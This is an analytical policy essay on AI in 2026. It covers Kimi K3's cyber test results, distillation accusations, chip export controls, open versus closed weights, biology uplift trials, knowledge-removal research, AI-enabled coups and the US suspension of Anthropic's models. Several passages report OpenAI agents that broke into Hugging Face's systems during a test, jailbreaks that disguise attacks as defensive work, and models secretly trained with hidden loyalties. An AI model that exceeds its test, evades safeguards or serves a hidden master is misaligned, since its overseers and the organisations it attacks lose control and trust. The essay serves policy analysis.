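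A week later, however, two government institutes published a test in which K3 fell well short of the leading models. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether K3 could turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks. K3 never managed to run code of its own choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the most capable models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In the assessment's simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best models finished it six and seven times.

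The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their maximum ability. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. K3 was close to the frontier in ordinary programming but well behind it in hacking. Moonshot later published the weights under its own contract terms, TechInformed reports, so anyone could get a copy.

### Whether Moonshot copied Claude

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. The Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI* reports his claim that Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched quickly between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. He also said it had acquired servers with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips and used others in Thailand, "likely to train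 its AI models". The day before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had threatened sanctions and said officials were finding "watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones.

Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's answers had been used to build K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Huang also disagreed with the White House account, according to Stan (2026, *White House*).

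Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that K3's gains came from changes to its architecture, not from distillation. One of its employees, Randy Xian, mocked the accusation on X by pointing out that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot would have had to train a frontier model in 15 days. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes researchers who called the charge "political" and "reckless", and who noted that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reports that Beijing had already rejected similar accusations, crediting domestic research, investment and international cooperation.

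Xian's argument is weaker than it looks. Fable came out in June, and foreign users didn't lose access until 12 June, so Moonshot could have had a few days with it before access returned on 1 July. More importantly, developers don't need distillation for all of training. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that distillation mainly affects post-training, the later stage in which a developer refines a model for particular tasks. Fifteen days is almost certainly too short to build K3 from scratch, but it might be long enough to refine it. Moonshot could also have been learning from older Claude models for months.

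In February Anthropic accused Moonshot of using fraudulent accounts for more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude, aimed at skills such as coding and reasoning. If each exchange ran to 2,000 tokens (an illustrative figure), the total would be about 7 billion. That is less than a thousandth of a 16-trillion-token pretraining run, but a lot of material for post-training. In September Anthropic reported nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation by several Chinese developers, including Moonshot. OpenAI has made similar accusations against people associated with Moonshot. Both companies would benefit from a crackdown, and outsiders can't examine the account records.

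Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety group Redwood Research, analysed K3's answers statistically and found that it called itself Claude in a significant share of them, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. That fits distillation from Claude, but a model can also pick up the name from text by Claude that other people have posted online. Moonshot could help settle the matter by disclosing its training data, but NVIDIA's description of the model lists even the amount of training text as undisclosed.

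The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's poor results in hacking. The public versions of American models have safeguards against hacking requests, so a developer training on their answers would collect few good examples of attacks. A shortage of compute or a decision to train for other things would explain the results equally well.

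The most telling evidence came from inside China in November, when a person familiar with Moonshot's work told Reuters that American safeguards against distillation had slowed the company down, and that it had begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). The source is anonymous, but the statement is against Moonshot's interest. Moonshot has probably made substantial use of American models' outputs, but nobody has publicly shown that it used Fable for K3, or how much worse K3 would have been without such help. Moonshot's engineers are clearly good as well. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) also attributes Z.ai's strong results first of all to the company being "very good at what they do".

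By December the US government had decided against banning open weights, and its main new measure concerned computing power. That measure could affect Moonshot more than any finding about K3 would.

### Controlling the chips

American law can restrict many of the chips used to train AI in Beijing, even though it doesn't govern the training itself. Since 2022 Nvidia has needed an export permit to ship its H100, a widely used AI chip, to China. The controls also cover chips made in Taiwan with American technology.

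In his July post on Anthropic's website, Amodei bases his case for the controls on China's limited production of advanced chips and on scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve predictably as developers add compute. He fears that an authoritarian government with the strongest models could gain permanent military superiority or repress its people far more deeply. This fear applies whether or not the government publishes the weights, since the most dangerous model might be trained in secret for the army and the security service.

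Huang has argued the opposite for years. In May 2025 he called the export controls "a failure", saying they had taken much of the Chinese market from Nvidia and pushed Chinese companies to develop their own chips faster. He would rather have the world's developers depend on American hardware. Huang is not neutral, because Nvidia loses sales under the controls, but his prediction about Chinese chips can be tested against events.

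He won a partial victory in December 2025, when the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department approved about two dozen companies, some with ties to blacklisted firms or to suppliers of China's military. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent. If those chips performed like H100s and ran at 40% of their rated speed, they could carry out 10²⁶ operations in about three weeks. But none had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments to China.

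Chinese developers have had other ways to get compute, and smuggling is one suspected route. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company where Alice Huang was an executive, was diverting Nvidia chips to China. Then Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, and the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure, but lawmakers have complained that it should have acted sooner.

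On 23 November 2026 the department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, so exporters need a permit to supply them and should expect a refusal. Chris McGuire, a former official who worked on export controls, thinks the listing will have almost no effect on chips made in Taiwan, because the department left out a provision it had used against similar companies. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* disagrees about the most advanced chips, which a separate rule already covers wherever they are made.

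Renting restricted chips abroad was easier than smuggling them, and until November it was largely legal. A Chinese company could train on chips in Malaysia or Thailand without importing any. The rule that took effect on 19 November requires overseas data centres to get a permit before providing companies based in China with more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. If they again run at 40% of their rated speed, 750 H100s would need more than a year to carry out 10²⁵ operations, so companies can still run small projects without a permit but can't train a frontier model. The rule also requires permits to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for qualifying American companies. Some operators already serving Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission.

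Moonshot rents its computing power and prefers overseas providers. According to the same Reuters report, it expects the gap between major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas access, and its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until the middle of 2027. Z.ai's GLM-5.5 is also late, partly because of safeguards against distillation. These estimates are anonymous, and a company has some reason to exaggerate the harm a new rule does to it. But they suggest that limited access to chips holds Chinese developers back more than Huang's account implies, since Moonshot's source said computing capacity in China couldn't make up the shortfall.

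Huang may still be right in the long run. Moonshot plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, and Z.ai and DeepSeek are already building systems with Huawei. Z.ai's stopgap release, GLM-5.4, has 750 billion parameters, and the company says a new design lets it match models three or four times as large. Chan expects the gap with American models to widen at first, but thinks China could eventually become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions. Paul Triolo, a consultant who also spoke to VOA, calls 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs.

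Congress may make the controls harder to relax. In early December lawmakers were trying to attach several chip bills to the annual defence act, which Congress almost always passes. These included the AI OVERWATCH Act, with its permanent ban, and the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to verify where their chips are. The Republican speaker of the House and the Democratic leader both supported adding chip restrictions. A statutory ban would prevent another decision like the one on the H200, but it wouldn't by itself detect smuggling.

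Export controls restrict who can train AI by country, whereas a licence restricts individual developers. A careless American laboratory can still buy all the chips it can afford. The controls therefore limit the number of developers abroad, but they don't select for careful ones anywhere.

### What a few months are worth

AISI calls the lag a "preparation time", in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before similar abilities become available without safeguards. How much it helps depends on how long the defence takes. If open models reach a dangerous skill six months after closed ones, defenders who start at once and need three months will finish with three months to spare. Defenders who need 36 months will be exposed for 30 of them, instead of all 36 if there were no lag.

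Limiting access works better for software, because a developer can give a strong model to security teams first, and many flaws can be fixed within weeks. But users must install the fixes, and attackers can learn from a published fix where the flaw was. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had turned public Firefox fixes that users hadn't yet received into working attacks for about $1,000 each. A six-month lead gives very little protection to a hospital that updates its machines once a year.

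The problem is worse in biology, where Amodei thinks capable models might quickly turn widely available materials into pandemic viruses, while defence would take years even in the best case. If he is right, a delay of a few months is nearly useless on its own. It could still help if researchers used the time to discover that the danger was real and governments then acted on the finding, for instance by restricting the materials.

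A lead also doesn't help defenders if they can't use the model. Keeping a laboratory's best model entirely secret would protect it from distillation, but hospitals and software companies would get no head start. Developers have tried to limit distillation and still give defenders a head start by letting approved organisations use the model first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview and OpenAI with GPT-6 Cyber. This depends on choosing those organisations well, and small ones, which often have the weakest defences, are the least likely to be chosen.

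### Licensing in one country

Suppose the United States licensed frontier training and China didn't. American officials could refuse to let a company train or release a dangerous model, but if a Chinese laboratory published a similar one six months later, Americans could download it. A ban on using foreign models would stop law-abiding businesses but few criminals. If Chinese developers are going to reach a capability anyway, American licensing would therefore delay its availability by roughly as long as they lag behind American developers.

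The lag wouldn't stay fixed, though. Strict licensing would slow American developers, which might let their rivals catch up. But it would also give those rivals fewer new models to distil, which might slow them too. Whether the lag would shrink or grow depends on how much of the Chinese laboratories' progress comes from copying, which the argument over K3 left unresolved.

Even without a treaty, national licensing can prevent accidents at the licensed laboratories, including escapes during testing like those of 2026. It can also give officials about six months' warning of what open models will be able to do. But it can't by itself permanently keep a capability from people who would misuse it. For that, the United States would need other governments to restrict their own developers, or to help it keep chips from developers that refuse restrictions. Moonshot has already stepped up its efforts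 to rent computing power in Europe.

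## Whether open weights help attackers or defenders more

Open-weight models match most of the capabilities of the leading closed models within months, and attackers and defenders can both download them. The signatories of the July letter published by Nvidia argue that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need "models with comparable capabilities" to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. They also expect many separate teams to find and fix more flaws than a few companies would. In his reply on Anthropic's website, Amodei wrote that it was "at least as likely" that broad access would help attackers more.

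Both could be right, because the letter is about cybersecurity and doesn't mention biology, while Amodei's example was a pandemic virus. Amodei's claim is also fairly modest, since "at least as likely" allows that defenders may gain more. Some signatories may not have agreed with the letter. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* reports that OpenAI was still lobbying against open weights after it signed.

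### Marginal risk

A model that explains something dangerous adds little risk if anyone could already find the explanation with a web search. The marginal risk of a model is the risk it adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for assessing it:

1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
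2. Establish how large the risk already is without open models.
3. Establish how well existing defences deal with it.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk that remains.
5. Judge how easily people could build new defences against the added risk.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. Those six hadn't established whether the risks were large or small. When the researchers applied the steps themselves, they judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, but considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because users can adapt an open image model to depict a particular person and run it on a phone.

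The answer also depends on what a tester compares the model with. Suppose each new open model makes some attack 10% more likely to succeed than the previous one. Each release would look almost harmless next to its predecessor, but after ten releases the success rate would be 2.6 times as high. A regulator who compared each model only with the best open model already available might approve all ten. Comparing every model with the tools available on a fixed date would show the cumulative increase.

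### Finding and fixing software flaws

Kapoor and colleagues worked through a cyber example in which a hacker or a government uses a model to search software for flaws. Attackers could already do this with older tools, such as programs that feed software unusual inputs until it fails. Defenders used the same tools, paid outsiders to report flaws and relied on several layers of protection. In February 2024 the researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search with open models. They expected defenders to benefit from AI too, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems.

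The low estimate from 2024 assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models wouldn't change the balance much. The evidence behind it is now old. An open-weight model has since turned Firefox fixes into working attacks. Although this was in a test rather than a real crime, it makes the estimate a poor guide to current models.

Giving both sides the same model can help either one. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. The defender's model finds each flaw with probability d, and the attacker's model finds each with probability a, independently. If the defender searches first and fixes everything it finds, the average number of flaws left for the attacker to discover is

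100 × a × (1 − d)

| Situation | Attacker's model finds 10% of flaws | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender uses no model | 10 | 50 | 90 |
| Defender uses the same model, and users install every fix | 9 | 25 | 9 |
| Defender uses the same model, but the average machine gets only 30% of the fixes | 10 | 43 | 66 |
| Defender's model finds 90% of flaws, and users install every fix | 1 | 5 | 9 |

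When both sides use the same model and users install every fix, attackers do best with a mediocre model, because a very good one lets defenders find and fix most of the flaws. Defenders would do even better if both sides tended to find the same flaws. But an attacker may need only one flaw, so leaving even a few unfixed is a bad result, and an organisation that rarely updates its machines loses most of the benefit of flaws that others find and fix.

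The signatories' argument is therefore strongest for software companies that search early and customers who update quickly. The case in the bottom row supports restricted access, because the defender has a better model than the attacker.

### Hugging Face's use of an open model

Hugging Face didn't have that advantage when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. It wanted to reconstruct what the agents had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first tried leading closed models through commercial services. This meant submitting large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, and the services' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

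The staff then ran the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 on the company's own computers. They used it to build a timeline of the attack, identify the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days. Neither the attack data nor the credentials left the company.

CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* gives the model more credit than Hugging Face does. Hugging Face says GLM-5.2 analysed the attack, but that its own monitoring system, which also uses language models, flagged it first. Still, fast analysis matters in an emergency, because a company has to know which passwords and keys to replace.

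Hugging Face didn't yet know that the intruder was running on OpenAI's models. In this case, a ban on open weights would have taken away the defender's tool without affecting the attacker's. But the attack came from a lab's test that went wrong, so it doesn't show how many criminals a free model would help.

Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own computers before an attack. It added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its chief executive, Delangue, went further, writing on X that all defenders need "more powerful models without restrictions".

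Closed developers can also respond by giving approved security teams more freedom than ordinary customers. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme after the attack, CNA reports. Developers hesitate to relax the rules for everyone because attackers in recent breaches had tricked models by presenting their work as defensive. At the time, Claude Fable 5 passed cybersecurity questions to an older model, and GPT-5.6 Sol had protections meant to block such work.

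| | Ordinary account with a closed model | Trusted access | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive work | Safeguards may refuse it | Approved teams can do more of it | No developer can refuse it |
| Data about the attack | Goes to the provider | Goes to the provider | Can stay in-house |
| What an attacker needs | A convincing disguise | An approved account, obtained by fraud or theft | A download and enough hardware |
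| What the developer can do about misuse | Close the account | Withdraw approval | Stop distributing the model, but not recall copies |

Unlike open weights, which give both sides the same model, trusted access can keep defenders ahead of attackers. But it helps only defenders who have already joined. The intruder moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and a company in that position can't wait until Monday for approval. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told CNA that restricting legitimate defenders while attackers have capable models puts the defenders at a disadvantage. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, wanted developers to replace uniform refusals with controlled access. A programme that approved defenders in advance, including small organisations, would largely address both men's concerns, though defenders would still have to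 send data outside their own systems.

### Novices in a laboratory

The biological threat is that a person with little training could use a model to make a dangerous virus. Much of the information needed was public before language models existed. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies in which models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding this information, and they suspect that information isn't the main obstacle. Practical skill is another possible obstacle, and researchers can test whether AI helps with it.

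Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran such a test between June and August 2025 and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups could use the web, but only one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The participants worked alone on five tasks in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Together the tasks resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the researchers used a harmless virus common in gene therapy. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

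Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three central tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is far too small to show that AI helped or hindered them. On one of the three tasks, growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. That gap just missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range ran from 0.74 times (a slight hindrance) to 2.62 times. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22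 stages the researchers tracked, but both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The researchers used closed models with the safety classifiers (separate programs that block dangerous requests) turned off, so participants had something closer to an open-weight model than an ordinary customer gets. GPT-5, the newest OpenAI model in the trial, scored about the same on Epoch's general index as Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released in January 2026. The trial therefore roughly shows what a novice could get from open weights at the start of 2026. Models of late 2026 are more capable and better at carrying out long tasks with other software, so the trial is a poor guide to what they offer.

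The trial's design could have made AI look more or less useful than it would be to a real attacker. Participants had only four hours of training in using the models, and a determined person would practise longer. But they had a fully equipped laboratory with the materials in stock, which an attacker would have to obtain. The trial included only novices, so it can't show how much a model would help someone who already had the practical skills.

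A second study from February 2026 found a much larger effect on computer-based work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets for which expert scores existed. The models often did better alone than when novices used them. The two studies suggest that models had become very good at explaining biology before they could help beginners much with lab work.

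Even a modest effect could matter if the harm is large enough. Suppose 100 people a year tried to make a pandemic virus and each had a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding (both figures are invented). The world could expect one success a century. If a model made success 1.42 times as likely, the world could expect one every 70 years, or one every 38 years if the effect were at the top of the trial's range. The interval would be even shorter if the model also encouraged more people to try.

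Defence is also slower in biology than in software, as Amodei argues. His best-case example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines, which he describes as taking several years. American regulators authorised the first vaccine eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, so developing a vaccine can take less time than he implies. But vaccinating most of the world took much longer, and the virus had killed many people by then.

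A hospital with the same model as an attacker can search its software for flaws, but it can't use the model to make its patients immune. The signatories' argument for equal access is therefore much weaker for biological attacks than for cyberattacks. The controls on genetic material that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend would help whether or not model weights are open, but they don't justify making the rest of an attacker's work easier.

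### Making open weights harder to misuse

A developer could try to publish a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge. Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't achieve this, because the knowledge stays in the weights and further training can make the model use it again. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier attempts to make safeguards tamper-resistant consistently failed within several hundred steps of further training, and often sooner. Even training for an innocent purpose can weaken a model's safeguards.

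O'Brien and colleagues instead removed the material before the model could learn it. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. Some were trained on unfiltered data. For the others, software first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats. The stricter filter discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the main collection, while a milder version used a second program to keep harmless ones in the final phase of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

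The filtered models did much worse on questions about biological threats, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. They then tried to restore that knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times as well as models with the best earlier safeguards.

That is a large improvement, but 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the models' original training data. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to do some further training could do more at little extra cost. They think good data might be the real obstacle, since the harmless test material they used cost more than $200,000 to produce.

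A filtered model could still answer the questions when given a document containing the relevant facts, a weakness that matters more as models gain search tools. A second safeguard reduced this problem, but none of the combined defences held up when the researchers also retrained the model. They point out that a person who can find such a document could read it without the model's help. The models were small and weak by 2026 standards, and the test used multiple-choice questions, not laboratory work.

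Filtering a model's training data also withholds the removed knowledge from legitimate users such as vaccine researchers. The modular method that Amodei mentioned in July could let a developer provide that knowledge only to approved users. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between the research company AE Studio and Anthropic, describes adding a small removable module to a model for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology papers, for example, the virology module always learns from them, while the rest of the model learns from them only some of the time. Deleting the module afterwards removes much of the model's virology knowledge.

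They scored each model against an ordinary one trained on everything. A score of 1 means the model predicts text on a subject as well as the ordinary model, and 0.5 means it does only as well as the ordinary model did halfway through training. In a small experiment with children's stories on 48 topics, the modular model averaged 0.95 on topics it was supposed to keep, compared with 0.96 for models trained on filtered data. On one topic it was supposed to lose, it scored 0.61 and the filtered model 0.65. The modular model could still predict text on that topic fairly well, probably because children's stories are so similar whatever their topic.

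Roland and colleagues next trained a model with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting a subject's module worked nearly as well as never training on that subject. With four modules, one training run gives 16 versions of the model, each of which would otherwise need its own run. The method also beat filtering when half the data had no subject labels, which is useful because nobody can perfectly label a collection the size of the internet.

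The researchers repeated the experiment at seven sizes, up to 5 billion parameters. Once the module was removed, larger models fell further behind the ordinary model on virology. But Roland and colleagues note in their summary that the larger models still had more virology knowledge than the smaller ones. An attacker cares about what a model can do in absolute terms. The researchers also tested recovery with only about half a million tokens of further training, some 600 times less than in the *Deep Ignorance* tests.

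For an open release, a developer could delete the sensitive modules before publishing the weights and offer the full model only through its own service. Nobody has shown that this works for a frontier model. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the research as preliminary, and the company hasn't used the method in any Claude model. The tests measured how well the models predict text, not whether they can carry out a task. Some dangerous knowledge may be impossible to separate from useful knowledge.

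Hacking ability looks harder to remove from a model than virology knowledge, because it draws so heavily on ordinary programming. This fits Moonshot's experience with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lost less than ten percentage points on its hacking test after the company removed cybersecurity data. Developers could therefore have the most success removing knowledge in biology, where public access helps defenders least.

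### How closed models fail

The letter's signatories point out that outsiders can also breach or misuse closed models. An attacker can open an account and jailbreak the model by disguising a harmful request. If a safeguard catches 99% of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. The real chance may be lower, because a developer that notices the failed attempts can close the account and improve the safeguard. With an open-weight model, the attacker can practise in private for as long as necessary.

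Monitoring is least reliable when harmful and legitimate work look the same. Kapoor and colleagues note that searching a program for flaws isn't necessarily misuse, so a developer may not recognise an attacker even when it can read every request. There are fewer innocent reasons to ask for help with a pandemic virus, so monitoring by the developer of a closed model is more useful in biology.

Theft is a more serious failure because a thief who copies a closed model's weights can run them without the developer's filters or monitoring, while defenders outside the company have no copy to study. At first, only one group would gain the model, instead of the whole world. That advantage over open release would last if the thief were a government that kept the model secret, but would end if the thief posted it online. If modular training works at a larger scale, developers could keep the sensitive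 modules off most of their servers, so a thief who broke into one of those servers would get a model without them.

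## What a few developers, or one, could do with their power

Closed models keep dangerous abilities away from most criminals, but they leave those abilities with the developers and any government that can give them orders. A strict limit on who builds AI could therefore prevent disasters caused by criminals but make it more likely that a few people use AI to take power and keep it.

### How AI could help a small group seize power

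Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper published by the research organisation Forethought. They considered future AI systems that would outperform human experts at military planning, weapons design and hacking. Heads of government, military commanders and the heads of AI companies would be best placed to misuse these systems.

Today even a dictator depends on soldiers to obey, officials to carry out decisions, and most of the population to keep working. When hard-line Soviet officials tried to depose Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, the coup collapsed in three days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building. A leader whose soldiers and officials were AI systems might not need anyone's consent.

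Copies of one model also tend to behave alike, which makes the loss worse. Suppose a plot needs 20 commanders, and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing (an invented figure). All 20 would obey only about 12% of the time. If 20 copies of one model replaced them and all made the same choice, with the same 10% chance of refusing, the plot would go ahead 90% of the time. The leader might also be able to retrain the model until it stopped refusing.

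A chief executive, an employee or a foreign spy could instead secretly train a model to serve one person while it appeared to serve its users. Armies and ministries might then adopt the model without knowing about this hidden loyalty. If AI systems help to build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also worry about exclusive access to the most capable models. Developers already use new models internally before selling them. If AI did most AI research, the gap between internal and public models could grow quickly. A few people would then command the equivalent of a huge staff of expert strategists, hackers and engineers, while courts, newspapers and rival companies had much weaker systems.

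Having more developers reduces some of these risks. A rival with a similar model ends exclusive access, and its engineers know enough to look for hidden loyalties in other companies' products. But five developers can sell obedient AI soldiers to a president as easily as one can, so more developers won't preserve soldiers' power to refuse orders. The paper recommends training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, whoever gives the order.

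Nobody has attempted a coup of this kind, and the argument assumes AI that can reliably do much of the work of an army or a state. The agents of 2026 aren't that reliable. A would-be dictator whose agents behaved like the ones that attacked Hugging Face would also have trouble controlling them. But by the time AI is reliable enough for a coup, the people who would have to agree to new checks may already hold the power, which is a good reason to set up the checks early.

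### The argument against a single project

A single national project looks like the worst arrangement if the worry is concentration of power. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively reaches that conclusion. It calls centralisation "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power, but says the overall answer is very unclear. Forethought also published *AI-Enabled Coups*, so the two papers don't independently support each other.

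The strongest argument for a single project is security. If five companies each have their own security system, a thief needs to get through only the weakest. One project could have the government's best protection and more money to spend on security. But it would also be a much more attractive target, and foreign governments might attack it earlier and harder. The government could instead protect several companies, or require them to protect themselves. Forethought thinks that merging the projects would do more to keep model weights from ordinary thieves than from China, which has the resources for a serious attempt and would have a stronger motive to make one.

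Merging the Western companies into one project would also end the race between them, though teams inside the project might still compete. How much this would improve safety depends on how well a government could otherwise regulate the companies, and on how much competition was already encouraging them to scrutinise each other and publish safety research.

The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling Western chips could speed up the American project and lengthen its lead, giving it time to pause later, when pausing mattered most. But China might merge its own projects in response, and bureaucracy could slow the American one. If the government had justified the project as a way to beat China, it might find a pause politically impossible.

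A single project would concentrate power more than several competing developers would. Companies that compete for customers have to sell good models cheaply, so many people can use models close to the best. A project without rivals could keep its best model to itself. It would also probably work more closely with the president, who would not have to divide attention among several developers. Few outside experts would be able to expose wrongdoing.

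Whether a merger of developers seems worthwhile depends largely on how likely someone thinks AI is to escape human control. Suppose a merger cut that risk by a fifth but added three percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship. The three added points would outweigh the reduction for someone who puts the risk of losing control at 10%, because a fifth of that is two points, but not for someone who puts it at 50%, where the reduction is ten points. Forethought puts the risk from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many others do, and doubts that a merger would reduce it much.

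### The American order of June 2026

The US government already has a good deal of control over private developers, as its order to Anthropic showed. On 12 June 2026, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent the company a letter saying it would need an export permit before it let any foreign national use its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees.

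The two models were the same underlying system. Fable 5 was on general sale with safeguards, while Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards lifted and was available to about 50 approved organisations. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* explains that Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign. The company therefore switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

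The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a permit without creating a rule for others. According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, the letter relied partly on a 2018 law about emerging technologies essential to national security. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the letter the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

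The stated ground was national security, but the letter gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company understood that officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable. CNN identified the partner that found it as Amazon, as NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports. (Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and sells its models.)

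Anthropic said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said a demonstration had found a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. If so, the order was out of proportion to the danger. But this account comes from the company that lost the sales, and officials may have had evidence they didn't put in the letter.

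The department eased the restriction on 26 June, letting selected American companies and agencies use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. The company restored Mythos 5 only for approved American organisations, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026).

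Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). Congress had passed no law requiring such approval. Anthropic also agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models (Ghaffary and Eastland, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*). For those 18 days, a single official could in effect grant or refuse a licence for one company's models without any published standard.

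The order also affected OpenAI, which at the government's request first offered GPT-5.6 Sol only to partners the administration had approved. OpenAI said this kind of oversight "should not become the long-term default", but it complied without an order. Having two rival developers therefore checked the government less than one might expect.

### Britain's reaction

The British government spent the weekend after the order asking the White House to restore British access. A source close to President Trump told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of an exemption (Stan, 2026, *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*). Britain did not get one, even though it is one of America's closest allies and its AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before release.

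In the House of Lords, Baroness Kidron asked whether relying on American companies for health, education and security had become a national weakness. Baroness Lloyd, replying for the government, didn't directly answer the question about security. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* reports that she said Britain should build technologies "that no one else can do without". Such technologies would give Britain something to bargain with, a less ambitious goal than replacing American models and probably a more realistic one.

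In August the British government was urgently estimating what it would cost the economy to lose access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Fakti.bg's *UK Urgently Assesses Economic Impact of Potential Loss of Access*. It was also putting £1.1 billion into computing equipment and £500 million into a fund for British AI. The equipment budget is about 2% of the $80 billion that Microsoft planned to spend on data centres in one year.

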